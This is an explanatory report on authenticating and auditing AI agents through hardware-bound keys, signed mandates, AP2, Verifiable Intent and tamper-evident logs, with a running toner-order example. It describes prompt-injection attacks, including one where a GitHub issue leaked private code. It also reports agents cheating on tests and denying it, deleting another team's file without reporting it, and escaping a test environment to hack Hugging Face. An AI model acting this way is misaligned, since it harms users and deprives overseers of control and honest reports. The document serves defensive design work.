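The runtime fills in the origin, as a browser normally would, using the address of the live encrypted connection. The agent can ask to order toner, but it can't choose the address that goes into the signature. If a hidden instruction sends the agent to a copy of the supplier's site, the Agent Authenticator has no key for that address. This doesn't protect against a hidden instruction on the supplier's real site, because the Agent Authenticator has a key for that address.

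The supplier also needs to know how well the hardware protects the key. Attestation formats differ between manufacturers, so the Agent Authenticator translates them into four levels. The key is stored in software at level 0, in a keystore without separate hardware at level 1, and in a dedicated chip at level 2. At level 3, the hardware also isolates the agent's code. A service can then write a rule such as "publishing requires level 2 and human approval" without naming any product.

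### Using the mandate as the login challenge

A mandate identifies the agent's key by its hash and lists the services and actions it covers, the actions that need Ana's fresh approval, and an end date. It also sets a minimum hardware level and says whether the agent may pass a narrower mandate to another agent. Registration at the supplier works like this:

1. The runtime asks the supplier to register an agent, and the supplier returns a random number.
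2. The Agent Authenticator creates a key pair for this supplier and an attestation tied to the number.
3. It shows Ana a draft of the mandate in plain language, on her computer or her phone.
4. Ana signs the mandate with her passkey.
5. The supplier verifies the attestation, her signature and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key in her account as a credential that it can revoke separately.

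Step 4 works with existing authenticators because the mandate's hash takes the place of the random challenge in a WebAuthn login. If *M* is the mandate, *H* a hash function and *a* Ana's private key, then

$$\text{challenge} = H(M), \qquad W = \mathrm{Sign}_{a}\big(\text{authenticator data} \;\|\; \text{SHA-256}(\text{client data})\big)$$

The client data contains the challenge, so the signature *W* covers the whole mandate. If someone changes 300 euros to 3,000, the hash no longer matches. The hash isn't random like a login challenge, but an attacker would gain little by replaying the signature, because it supports only the same mandate for the same key.

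However, Ana's authenticator can't show her what she is signing, just as it can't for an order at checkout. Her passkey prompt looks the same whether she is logging in or giving an agent permission to spend money, so she has to rely on the software that displays the draft.

It therefore matters which site Ana's passkey belongs to, and Ganesan's registration steps don't specify which. If it is her passkey for the supplier, only the supplier's pages can request the signature. But the supplier, or a malicious script on its pages, could present a mandate as a login, which would give Ana a plausible reason to dispute the mandate later. If the passkey belongs to her company's identity provider, the supplier can't trick her like this, but it depends on the company to tell it which public key is hers. The second arrangement seems better for a company account, but a private customer may have only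 the first.

### What the agent's key signs

For each request that needs a signature, the Agent Authenticator fills in a record called AgentData, which corresponds to the authenticator data in FIDO2. For the toner order it might look like this, with invented field names and shortened values:

```json
{
  "rp_id": "supplier.example",
  "origin": "orders.supplier.example",
  "challenge": "9f3c...",
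  "credential": "agent-12-supplier",
  "mandate_hash": "51d0...",
  "assurance_level": 2,
  "counter": 318,
  "action": { "type": "purchase_order", "item": "toner", "total": "480.00 EUR" },
  "mb": true,
  "ha": true
}
```

The "action" field is the biggest departure from FIDO2, which has no equivalent. The last two fields are flags that replace user presence and user verification. "mb" means the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha" means a human approved this specific action.

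The supplier doesn't have to take either flag on trust. It has the mandate, so it can check the first one itself. If the second is set, the agent's signature has to come with another passkey signature by Ana. With *D* for the AgentData and *p* for the agent's private key, the two signatures are

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{p}(D), \qquad V = \mathrm{Sign}_{a}\big(\text{authenticator data} \;\|\; \text{SHA-256}(\text{client data with challenge } H(D))\big)$$

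Because *V* depends on the hash of *D*, which contains the supplier's fresh challenge, Ana's approval is good for this action only.

Ana's approval is a normal passkey signature, and the evidence that a person made it is still the presence flag that her authenticator set. If her passkey is in a password manager that the agent can operate, the agent might be able to approve its own requests. Ganesan recommends an approver passkey that can't leave its device.

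### The 480-euro order with a 300-euro limit

On 30 November, Ana signs a mandate that lets her purchasing agent buy toner from the supplier until the end of the year. The agent may spend up to 300 euros per order by itself. It needs her approval for orders between 300 and 500 euros, and it may not place orders above 500.

The next morning at 9:36 the agent asks to order toner for 480 euros. The Agent Authenticator finds that the order needs approval and sends a summary to Ana's phone. Ganesan calls this a step-up. It works in the same way whether the agent is running on her laptop or in a data centre, since the request goes to her own device. Ana reads the summary on the train and approves it with her fingerprint at 9:39. The Agent Authenticator sends the signed record to the supplier, which checks, in this order, that

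1. the agent's credential exists and nobody has revoked it
2. the domain and origin are the supplier's own
3. the challenge is fresh and unused
4. the agent's signature is valid
5. the counter has gone up
6. the mandate's hash matches the one on file, and the mandate hasn't expired
7. the mandate permits the action
8. the hardware level satisfies both the mandate and the supplier's own policy
9. Ana's approval is attached and covers this AgentData, if the action requires it.

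The supplier then issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key with DPoP, and the agent uses it to place the order at 9:40.

An order for 280 euros would have gone through without Ana's phone. The Agent Authenticator would not have signed an order for 4,800 euros, and if someone had tampered with the authenticator, the supplier would have rejected the order at step 7.

If the supplier keeps these records, it has Ana's own signature on the 480-euro order. None of the delegate accounts, FIDO2 delegation schemes or OAuth tokens described so far provides that. For the 280-euro order, it has her signature on the mandate and the agent's on the order. A prompt injection could still have caused either order, but Ana had a chance to notice before she signed the larger one.

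Ana's approval covers the AgentData, but the agent places the order with a token, and DPoP doesn't protect the content of the request. If the token allowed orders in general, the agent could use her one approval to buy something else, or to buy the toner twice. To prevent this, the supplier would have to write the approved order into the token and accept the token only once.

The counter check is also stricter than in WebAuthn, because a counter that fails to rise leads straight to revocation. Requests are more likely to arrive out of order when an agent sends several at once than when a person logs in, so an agent could lose its credential even if no attack occurred.

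### Revoking the agent's credential

The supplier stores the agent's key separately, so deleting it affects neither Ana's passkey nor Ben's access. Ganesan lists five things that revoke a credential: the mandate expires, an administrator intervenes, the company's identity provider ends the session, the hardware fails a new attestation, or the log of the agent's actions has a break. The list doesn't include Ana deciding to revoke it herself, but the supplier could easily put a "remove" button next to each agent in her account settings.

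The Agent Authenticator also subscribes to Shared Signals, an OpenID Foundation standard through which organisations notify each other of security events. When the identity provider revokes an agent, the Agent Authenticator destroys the agent's keys. That stops new signatures everywhere, but tokens already issued may still work until they expire.

### Five incidents and no implementation

Ganesan hasn't built a full Agent Authenticator, so there are no measurements of its speed, security or usability. His security analysis is an informal argument, and he plans to check its main claims with a protocol verifier. He also judges that the design would have blocked three of five attacks from 2025 and 2026 and contained the other two, a qualitative assessment based on the incident reports.

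In one of the "blocked" attacks, malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and had AI tools on those machines search for secrets. In another, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into its victims' software packages. Ganesan argues that the Nx malware would have found no credentials on disk, and that Shai-Hulud would have needed human approval for each package it published.

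This seems right for the agents' credentials. But many developers keep their own keys and tokens on the same machines, and the Agent Authenticator doesn't remove those. The Nx attack would fail completely only if developers also stopped storing their own secrets in files, and the worm would fail completely only if the package registries stopped accepting ordinary tokens. The two verdicts of "contained" are weaker and easier to accept. In the attack through a public GitHub project, for example, a mandate limited to named projects would have put most of the private code out of reach.

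Ganesan acknowledges other weaknesses. Hardware can stop malicious software from copying the agent's key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program is requesting a signature. The Agent Authenticator signs only for processes it has launched, but someone with administrator rights can get around that check. People may also tire of the approval requests, a question Ganesan leaves to user studies.

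### A delegation credential from a cloud wallet

FIDO4VC, a system that combines passkeys with digital credentials, takes a similar approach. Its *Use Cases* describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight below a certain price and before a deadline. The user's wallet creates a credential that contains the agent's public key, the type of action, a spending limit and an expiry time. Creating it requires a new passkey signature, which records that the user authorized this delegation and when. The airline can check the credential without contacting an authorization server.

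The wallet is in the cloud, and presenting a credential from it normally requires a new passkey signature. An agent that books a flight at night can't supply one, so it presumably has to prove possession of its own key instead.

FIDO4VC also relies on Apple, Google or Microsoft to sync the user's passkey between devices. Syncing is convenient for a diploma that someone may need in ten years, but it makes a delegation easier to forge. Anyone who takes over Ana's iCloud account could create a credential for their own agent, with any limit they liked. FIDO4VC acknowledges this as the remaining risk, but also lists a "hardware-bound" private key as a property of the system. A key that syncs isn't bound to one piece of hardware, so a service that wanted that protection would have to require a passkey that doesn't sync.

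### AP2: a mandate for the shop and one for the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies mandates to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which tells the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which tells the payment companies what it may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, and a closed one covers a finished basket. With a limit of 300 euros, a toner order would work like this:

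1. Ana's agent drafts two open mandates containing her limits and the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a payment app, shows her the limits and obtains her signature. No language model may be involved in this step.
3. The agent fills a basket at the supplier, which signs the contents and the price.
4. If the total is 280 euros, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and submits them together with Ana's open ones. The supplier compares the basket with her limits, and the company that provides the payment credential does the same for the payment.
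5. The agent receives a signed receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

If the total is 480 euros, the agent has to return to the trusted surface, and Ana signs the closed mandates herself. This has the same result as a step-up approval, but it needs no flag because the signature on the basket is hers.

AP2 improves on the Agent Authenticator in one respect, because the supplier signs the offer before anyone accepts it. In the UCP extension for AP2, which fits the mandates into a shop's ordinary checkout, the checkout mandate must contain the supplier's signed terms. Neither side can then claim that the price was different. The payment companies receive only a hash of the basket, which is enough to link the payment to the order.

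The greatest weakness for attribution is that Ana may not have signed anything. AP2 also accepts mandates from a list of trusted agent providers, and according to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the provider's key then replaces the user's. Such a mandate proves that the provider vouched for Ana's consent, so it is about as strong as an authorization server's record in OAuth. Even when the user does sign, AP2 calls for a "User Credential", which doesn't have to be a passkey.

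The protection against using a mandate twice is also weak. An agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it has received a rejection. But this rule depends on the shopping agent obeying it, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. If injected text made Ana's agent send the same 300-euro mandate to three shops, none of them could tell that the others had received it. A payment company that kept a record of used mandates could detect the reuse if all three payments went through it.

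AP2 leaves out delegation from one agent to another, so it wouldn't cover a broker's agent. It also doesn't specify who must keep the mandates and receipts, or for how long, although they are meant to serve as evidence in disputes.

### Verifiable Intent: a bank's signature at the start of the chain

Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent (VI)* with Google to work alongside AP2. The draft, at version 0.1, describes layers of signed credentials that provide evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a person gave it. According to the website Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the first layer, which connects the customer's identity to the card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second, which contains limits such as an amount. A third layer extends the chain to the agent's purchase.

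With the first layer, an outsider might not have to take the supplier's word that a key is Ana's. A bank has usually checked its customer's identity, and it has no stake in whether Ana ordered toner. If its credential also specifies the key that signs the second layer, as the chain seems to require, a judge could trace the limit to Ana without relying on the supplier's database. This works only for card payments, so someone else would have to vouch for Ana if the mandate were to read her invoices.

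Mastercard released the Verifiable Intent specification with a first reference implementation, and docs.rs' *Verifiable Intent (VI)* documents an independent implementation that verifies the chain and evaluates the limits.

### The FIDO Alliance's working groups

The proposals from Ganesan, Google and Mastercard all depend on services agreeing on a format. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two of its working groups would develop standards for agents. The new Agentic Authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people delegate actions to agents and how services tell a person's actions from an agent's. The Payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. Google and Mastercard have given it AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points, which the group may change.

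Their remit covers much of what a supplier lacks today. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the FIDO Alliance promises a way for agents to sign in for users without holding the users' raw credentials, with "transparency, auditability and revocation". The Agentic Authentication group plans to produce technical extensions, profiles and best practices. Shikiar, the Alliance's chief executive, also points to its certification programmes, which test whether products follow a specification.

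Neither group appears to have published a specification by late November. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), Shikiar still listed a phishing-resistant way for users to authorize agents, and limits that they can revoke, as part of "the work ahead". Much of the FIDO Alliance's conference on 19–21 October was about agents, but the working documents it released around that time were for digital wallets.

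EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is already asking for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The identity company iProov has proposed a protocol in which a provider asserts that a human was present and gave approval, and the assertion is tied to one machine-readable action (McConvey, *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, 2026). This resembles the "ha" flag, except that the supplier would rely on the provider's word instead of Ana's passkey.

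Meta, Sierra, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). A small supplier has good reason to wait until it knows which of these standards its customers' agents will use.

### What carries over from FIDO2

Most of the cryptography in FIDO2 suits an agent as well as a person. Only the parts that assume someone is sitting at the device have to change.

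| In FIDO2 | For an agent in Ganesan's design |
|---|---|
| A separate key for each service | The same |
| A fresh challenge for each login | The same |
| A private key that ideally never leaves its hardware | The same, but essential, because an agent may reveal any secret it can read |
| The browser supplies the origin | The runtime supplies it |
| Attestation is optional | The service needs it to judge whether the key is out of the agent's reach |
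| Presence and verification flags | A mandate, and Ana's signature on risky actions |
| The signature covers a login | The signature covers an action |

Unlinkability is only partial. The agent has a different key at each service, but detailed hardware attestation could reveal that two keys are on the same machine. Ganesan reduces this problem by sending services only the level from 0 to 3, and leaves a full solution to future work. A mandate that lists several suppliers would also reveal each supplier to the others, so Ana would do better to sign a separate one for each. AP2 solves this more neatly with a credential format that lets the agent reveal only the limits relevant to a purchase.

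### What services would have to change

Ana's authenticator can stay as it is, so the services would have to make nearly all the changes. The supplier would need a way to register agents and to store their keys and mandates in each account. It would have to accept signatures without a presence flag from those keys while still requiring the flag for Ana's own logins. Its ordering system would have to detect from the mandate that a 480-euro toner order needs approval. The supplier should also keep the mandate, the AgentData and both signatures after checking them, so that they can be used in a dispute.

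Ganesan tries to reduce this work by fitting the design into systems that services already run. In a company that uses ID-JAG, for example, the agent's signature can serve as the actor token, and the identity provider can take over the policy checks. The supplier would still have to verify the signatures itself.

If a service supports none of this, the Agent Authenticator can obtain an ordinary token through an intermediary and keep it hidden from the model. That protects the token from prompt injection and still gives Ana a log of what her agent did. But the supplier sees only what the token contains, and if that token is an API key, the supplier will record the toner order as Ana's.

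## Records of what an agent did, and what they cannot prove

Ana's signatures can settle a dispute over the toner only if the supplier keeps the data it checked, so that an outsider can repeat the check years later. Otherwise the supplier's only evidence is an entry in its own log.

### What to keep, and who signs it

The supplier should keep the signed mandate, request and approval, along with the time and result of its own check. A receipt signed by the supplier would also show that it accepted the order. Ana, the agent and the supplier can't produce each other's signatures, so their three signatures together are stronger evidence than a log that one company writes alone.

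If Ana's company replaces the agent's key in January and everyone deletes the old public key, nobody can verify the December signature. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, therefore expect organisations to keep old public keys, with evidence of who held each one and when it was valid. They also point out that a signed time is only the signer's statement of the time. A company could backdate an order by signing a false date.

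### How a missing record becomes visible

A signature reveals whether someone has altered a record, but not whether someone has deleted one. Ganesan addresses deletion through the Agent Authenticator, a separate program that holds an agent's keys and records every request it signs or refuses. Each record lists the agent, mandate, action, target and outcome. Records of refusals are also useful, because repeated requests for the wrong web address suggest that someone is trying to misdirect the agent.

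A hash chain links the records. If *r* is a record and *H* a hash function, the hash stored with record number *i* is

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Suppose someone at Ana's company deletes the record of her 9:39 approval. The next record contains a hash that depends on the deleted one, so it no longer matches the record before it. To hide the deletion, that person would have to recompute every later hash and re-sign every later record. Ganesan makes this harder by periodically replacing the signing key in a way that prevents a thief with today's key from signing records for earlier periods.

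But if the company could still produce those signatures, the shortened log would look intact. Someone else must therefore hold a copy of a hash. In Ganesan's design, every signed request to a service includes the latest hash, so the toner order gave the supplier a hash covering the agent's whole history up to that point. If the company later presents a different history, the supplier's copy won't match it.

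A transparency service does the same job for people who weren't involved in the transaction. It accepts signed records, adds them to a list that can only grow, and returns a receipt for each. SCITT, an architecture developed at the IETF, describes how such services work. Ganesan would periodically register the latest hash with such a service.

The list usually takes the form of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four records whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

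$$R = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

The service signs *R*. To prove that the third record is in the list, it supplies *d* and *H(a ‖ b)*, which anyone who has the record can use to recompute *R*. For a list of a million records, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. (Real systems also mark single records and pairs differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) A similar proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's list unchanged, and a service that had dropped a record couldn't produce it.

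The service could still cheat by showing Ana one list and the supplier another. Ana and the supplier can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received, and some systems also have an independent witness sign each root.

None of these methods can reveal an action that nobody recorded. An administrator can stop the Agent Authenticator, but Ganesan has it send a signed signal at regular intervals, so stopping it leaves a gap that others can see. He calls the result tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

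### Why an agent should not write its own record

An agent's own report of what it has done would often be accurate, but a prompt injection that makes the agent order the wrong thing can also make it describe the order falsely. An agent may also misreport without any outside influence. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

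An agent may also fail to report what it did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Ganesan therefore has the authenticator sign the records, with a key that the agent can't use. This covers every action that needs a credential, because the agent has to go through the authenticator to get a signature. Editing a file on Ana's laptop needs no credential, so it doesn't go through the authenticator. The software that runs the agent can report such edits, and Ganesan labels those records as coming from a less independent source.

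### The IETF draft on auditing agents

An investigator has to connect the traces that the toner order leaves with Ana, her company and the supplier. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft dated 7 September, proposes a common structure for this and distinguishes four types of record.

| Type of record | What it captures | In the toner order |
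|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | Ana asks the agent to restock the printer room |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another, with its limits | Ana lets the agent spend up to 300 euros per order by itself |
| Authorization transition | A change in what the agent may do | At 9:39 Ana's approval extends the permission to this 480-euro order |
| Action | A request at the point where it took effect | At 9:40 the supplier accepts the order |

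All four contain the same trace number, and each record also includes the number of the event that led to it, so an investigator can start from the delivery of unwanted toner and work back to the approval, the mandate and Ana's original words. The third type is the least familiar. An ordinary log might contain the agent's current permissions, but in a dispute the investigator needs to know what the agent was allowed to do at 9:40 on a particular morning, and can work that out from the sequence of permission changes.

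Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody will refund. With linked records, the user could find the step where the requirement "cheap" was lost and claim the money back from the right company.

The draft assumes that the agent may lie and that the record store is only partly trustworthy. The supplier's own record of the order has to confirm the agent's version, and important records also go to a transparency service. Attestation can help show that a record is authentic by adding evidence about the software that produced it. The transparency service shows that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since.

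The draft leaves some details unsettled. In one passage the agent writes the action records, but according to others, services and tools should record each request as they observed it, not as the agent reported it. Records made by the services and tools are clearly better evidence. The draft's definitions put the user in a token's "sub" field, but its example puts the agent there. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders.

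They list three problems that the architecture doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the parties, and a model whose own aims are bad. The first could easily occur in a dispute. If the supplier shipped the wrong toner, it has little reason to keep a careful record of the order.

#### From a declined request to a session in San Francisco

In May 2026 the two of them, with Pam Dingle of Microsoft, asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group called AUDIT. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) wrote that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happens, but that there is no common way to connect the parts. The group would have defined the records, a way to pass the trace number between services, and links to OAuth and other standards.

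The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's document history gives no reason. The IETF then gave the idea a place on the programme of its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. It included an overview of the architecture, three use cases, and half an hour of open discussion about what a working group should cover. The work is at an early stage, so a supplier that wants comparable records today has to agree on a format with each of its customers.

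### A bundle of evidence for each message

Common formats would let an investigator collect the records, but someone still has to judge whether they are enough. Alshammari and Bahsi propose packing the evidence for each message between agents into a file called an evidence bundle. A program can check the bundle offline, without contacting the companies involved. This helps when a company has gone out of business or when the log's operator is a party to the dispute.

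The reviewer first selects a policy, which is a list of the checks that this kind of dispute requires. If *B* is the bundle and *P* the policy, then

$$\mathrm{Accept}_P(B) \iff \text{every check in } P \text{ succeeds on } B$$

Acceptance therefore means little unless one knows the policy. A bundle can pass a lenient policy that never asked for a receipt, and the result then gives no support to a claim that the supplier received the order. Alshammari and Bahsi set out what each item supports and what it leaves open, which for the toner order comes to this:

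| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's signature | The agent's key signed this order | Whether the supplier received it |
| Proof from the log | The order is in the log | Whether anyone acted on it |
| The supplier's signed receipt | The supplier admitted the order for processing | Whether it shipped the toner |
| A witness's signature | A second party endorsed this state of the log | Whether log and witness colluded |
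| The chain of permissions | The agent had authority from Ana | Whether the order made sense |

A prototype was tested on 300 invented medical cases. In each, a doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders a scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an agent submits an insurance claim. This produced 1,200 valid bundles, typically between 4.6 and 6.9 kilobytes. Checking a claim took about 0.93 seconds on an ordinary computer, including program startup. Skipping the check of the log's earlier states reduced this to 0.35 seconds. A reviewer examining a few disputed orders would hardly notice either delay.

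Alshammari and Bahsi also damaged bundles in 17 ways, for example by altering a signature or removing a required witness statement, and the program rejected all 17. In a later test that used only genuine evidence, they replaced the scan result a claim referred to with another valid result from the same case and examination. The program accepted the wrong result in all 50 trials, and in 50 more when they repeated the test with an earlier result. It had checked that the result was valid and of the right kind, but not that the claim referred to it.

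In the corrected version, the claim's signature covers the hash of the particular result and its position in the log. This version rejected all 200 substitutions. The same mistake would be easy to make with toner orders. If Ana approved one order for 480 euros in December and the agent placed two, a carelessly written program might accept her one approval as evidence for both.

The results show that the method works on a small scale with synthetic data. The prototype's log and witness had different keys but ran under the same administration, so the tests don't show whether companies could find an independent witness. Prompt injection is out of scope, and a hijacked agent with a valid key and permission would produce a bundle that passes every check.

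### A valid credential and an action nobody wanted

In the 2025 attack through a public GitHub project, a stranger hid instructions in an issue, a kind of public comment. A coding agent followed them and used a developer's genuine access token to open a public pull request the developer never wanted. The pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read, exposed the contents of private projects.

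GitHub allowed the access because the token covered all the projects involved. Better records would have helped the investigation afterwards, but how much depends on what the investigator wants to find out.

| Finding | What could settle it | In the GitHub incident |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed? | The signature and a record of who held the key | A bearer token shows only that someone had the token |
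| Which software ran? | Attestation, for the parts it covers | The token works in any program |
| Who gave the authority? | A signed mandate | The developer, for every project |
| Who intended the action? | No credential | The stranger, judging by the issue |

Credentials can settle the first and third findings almost completely. If the agent had used its own key under a mandate from the developer, nobody could seriously dispute which key was used for the requests or what the developer had allowed.

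The second is harder. Attestation can show which program was running and its configuration, if the machine has suitable hardware. But an agent on a laptop often sends its text to a model on another company's servers. Evidence about the laptop then covers the agent's program but not the model that chose the actions.

For the fourth finding, the investigator needs the text that the agent read. If the records include the issue and the developer's request, they show that the developer asked for routine work and that a stranger asked for the private files. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the action, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the same model is still available, the investigator could run the agent many times with and without the issue and compare how often it opens the private projects, but this would give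 only a probability.

Agents sometimes do harm without an attacker's instructions. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nobody had planted an instruction to do this, and the agents' operators hadn't intended it. A record that contains no text from an attacker might look as if someone had deleted it, so investigators also need to consider that there may never have been any.

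### Asking the owner to approve

An obvious remedy is to ask a person for approval before the agent acts, as the Agent Authenticator does for the 480-euro order. Once Ana has signed, she can't easily argue that she wanted something else, so her signature can serve as evidence of her intent.

It works only if she reads what she approves. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known login attack in which a thief with a stolen password keeps sending confirmation requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "accept". An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its owner to do the same. NIST concludes that such approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

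Frequent requests weaken Ana's approvals as evidence, but this is easy to overlook because each approval makes the record look better. Suppose her agent asks 60 times a day and she taps "allow" within a second each time. The supplier then has 60 valid signatures, but a judge who knew the circumstances would give them little weight. A useful record would include the text Ana saw, how long she took to respond, and how many requests she had received that day.

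The usual reply is to ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. Ganesan's mandates do this by listing the actions that need approval. NIST mentions another approach, in which the person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. Ana would approve the purchase of toner, paper and staples as one plan, and the agent would contact her again only before departing from the plan.

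It seems right for an agent to ask for approval only rarely, but the choice of which actions require approval then matters a lot. In the GitHub case, publishing was the step that needed approval. Requiring approval for every pull request would have constantly interrupted a coding agent. Requiring it only when text moved from a private project to a public one would have led to few requests and covered the right step, but the software would have to track where the text came from.

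The wording of the request matters as much as its frequency. A user would probably have said yes to "Open a pull request?" but not to "Publish files from your private projects?" It is still not known whether people read even clear, infrequent requests, so the benefit of rare approvals is plausible but uncertain.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want a record of approvals, refusals, and cases in which the agent should have asked for approval but didn't. Those cases leave no approval to look for, so a reviewer can identify them only from the mandate.

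### Why the record should name the model

An agent's key doesn't show which model is behind it, although models behave very differently. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

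Gray Swan has results for 20 models. The table combines its figure for Gemini 4 Neon with those that InternetUA reports for the others.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

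The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a record that listed only "Gemini" would leave out most of what an investigator wants to know. These rates come from test scenarios, so they don't imply that an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 63% of toner orders. But they do show that reliability varies widely between models, and a record that an AI agent acted would not capture that difference.

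The model version matters for practical reasons too. If a model version turns out to have a fault, a company with good records can find every order it placed. An investigator needs to know the version to repeat the agent's run. A dispute about negligence may depend on whether the company chose a model with a poor track record for a task that involved money.

The examples in the IETF draft identify the agent and mark it as an agent, but they have no field for the model. A supplier could ask for one. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the supplier would usually have to trust what the developer or the agent's operator entered, because neither the agent's key nor the attestation of Ana's laptop proves which model answered. The entry should therefore include who provided the information.

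### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If her agent books a trip that exceeds her budget, the records can establish what happened, but who has to bear the cost is a legal question.

US law on electronic contracts predates today's AI agents but fits them fairly well. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by almost every state, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract even if no person was aware of it. The law attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be shown with any kind of proof, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked. The official comments treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

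The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, takes the same view. It treats a computer program as an instrument, not a legal agent. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. Under these rules, Ana's company would probably have to pay for toner that its agent ordered by mistake. The appeals court in the Perplexity case also treated a shopping agent as its user's tool, although on the much narrower question of website access.

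Ben, by contrast, can be an agent in the legal sense. If he spends more than Ana allowed, her company may still owe the money under apparent authority, which applies when the company's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think he had permission. A signed mandate binds Ana, but it also protects her, because a supplier that holds one with a limit of 300 euros can hardly say it believed an unapproved order for 480 was allowed. A court might well reason the same way about a program.

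Payments follow separate rules. In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers out of their bank accounts. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. According to the official interpretation, the customer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the permission given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Someone who gives an AI agent a banking password may be in the same position, although the rule uses the word "person" and it isn't obvious that a program is one.

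Customers have less to prove under European law. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the payment provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. Even then, a record that the card or login was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. As in the GitHub incident, a valid credential can be used for an action its owner didn't want. The payer still bears the loss if they were grossly negligent, and a bank could argue that giving an agent a password is gross negligence.

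Kühlewind and Birkholz cite PSD2 among the rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. They write that ordinary logs often record a payment without connecting it to anyone's approval. A bank that bears the burden of proof would have good reason to keep a mandate signed by the customer.

These rules mostly settle disputes between the owner and the shop or bank. Ana's company can still try to claim the money back from the maker of its agent. That claim depends on their contract and on records that show whether the fault lay in Ana's instruction, the agent or a stranger's text.

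### Identifying the agent without exposing its owner

The records that best explain an agent's actions also reveal the most about the person it works for. In Flanagan's example, an observer learns little from seeing that someone visited several airline websites. But the instructions that person gives an agent might reveal that they need a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs to know all of this.

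Her main concern is that services could combine what they know. If an agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a housing site, they can link its activities, and through them the person's. She points out that a service can sometimes establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and may not need to identify the agent at all. An airline that has been paid has less need to know who is behind the agent than a bank about to move someone's savings.

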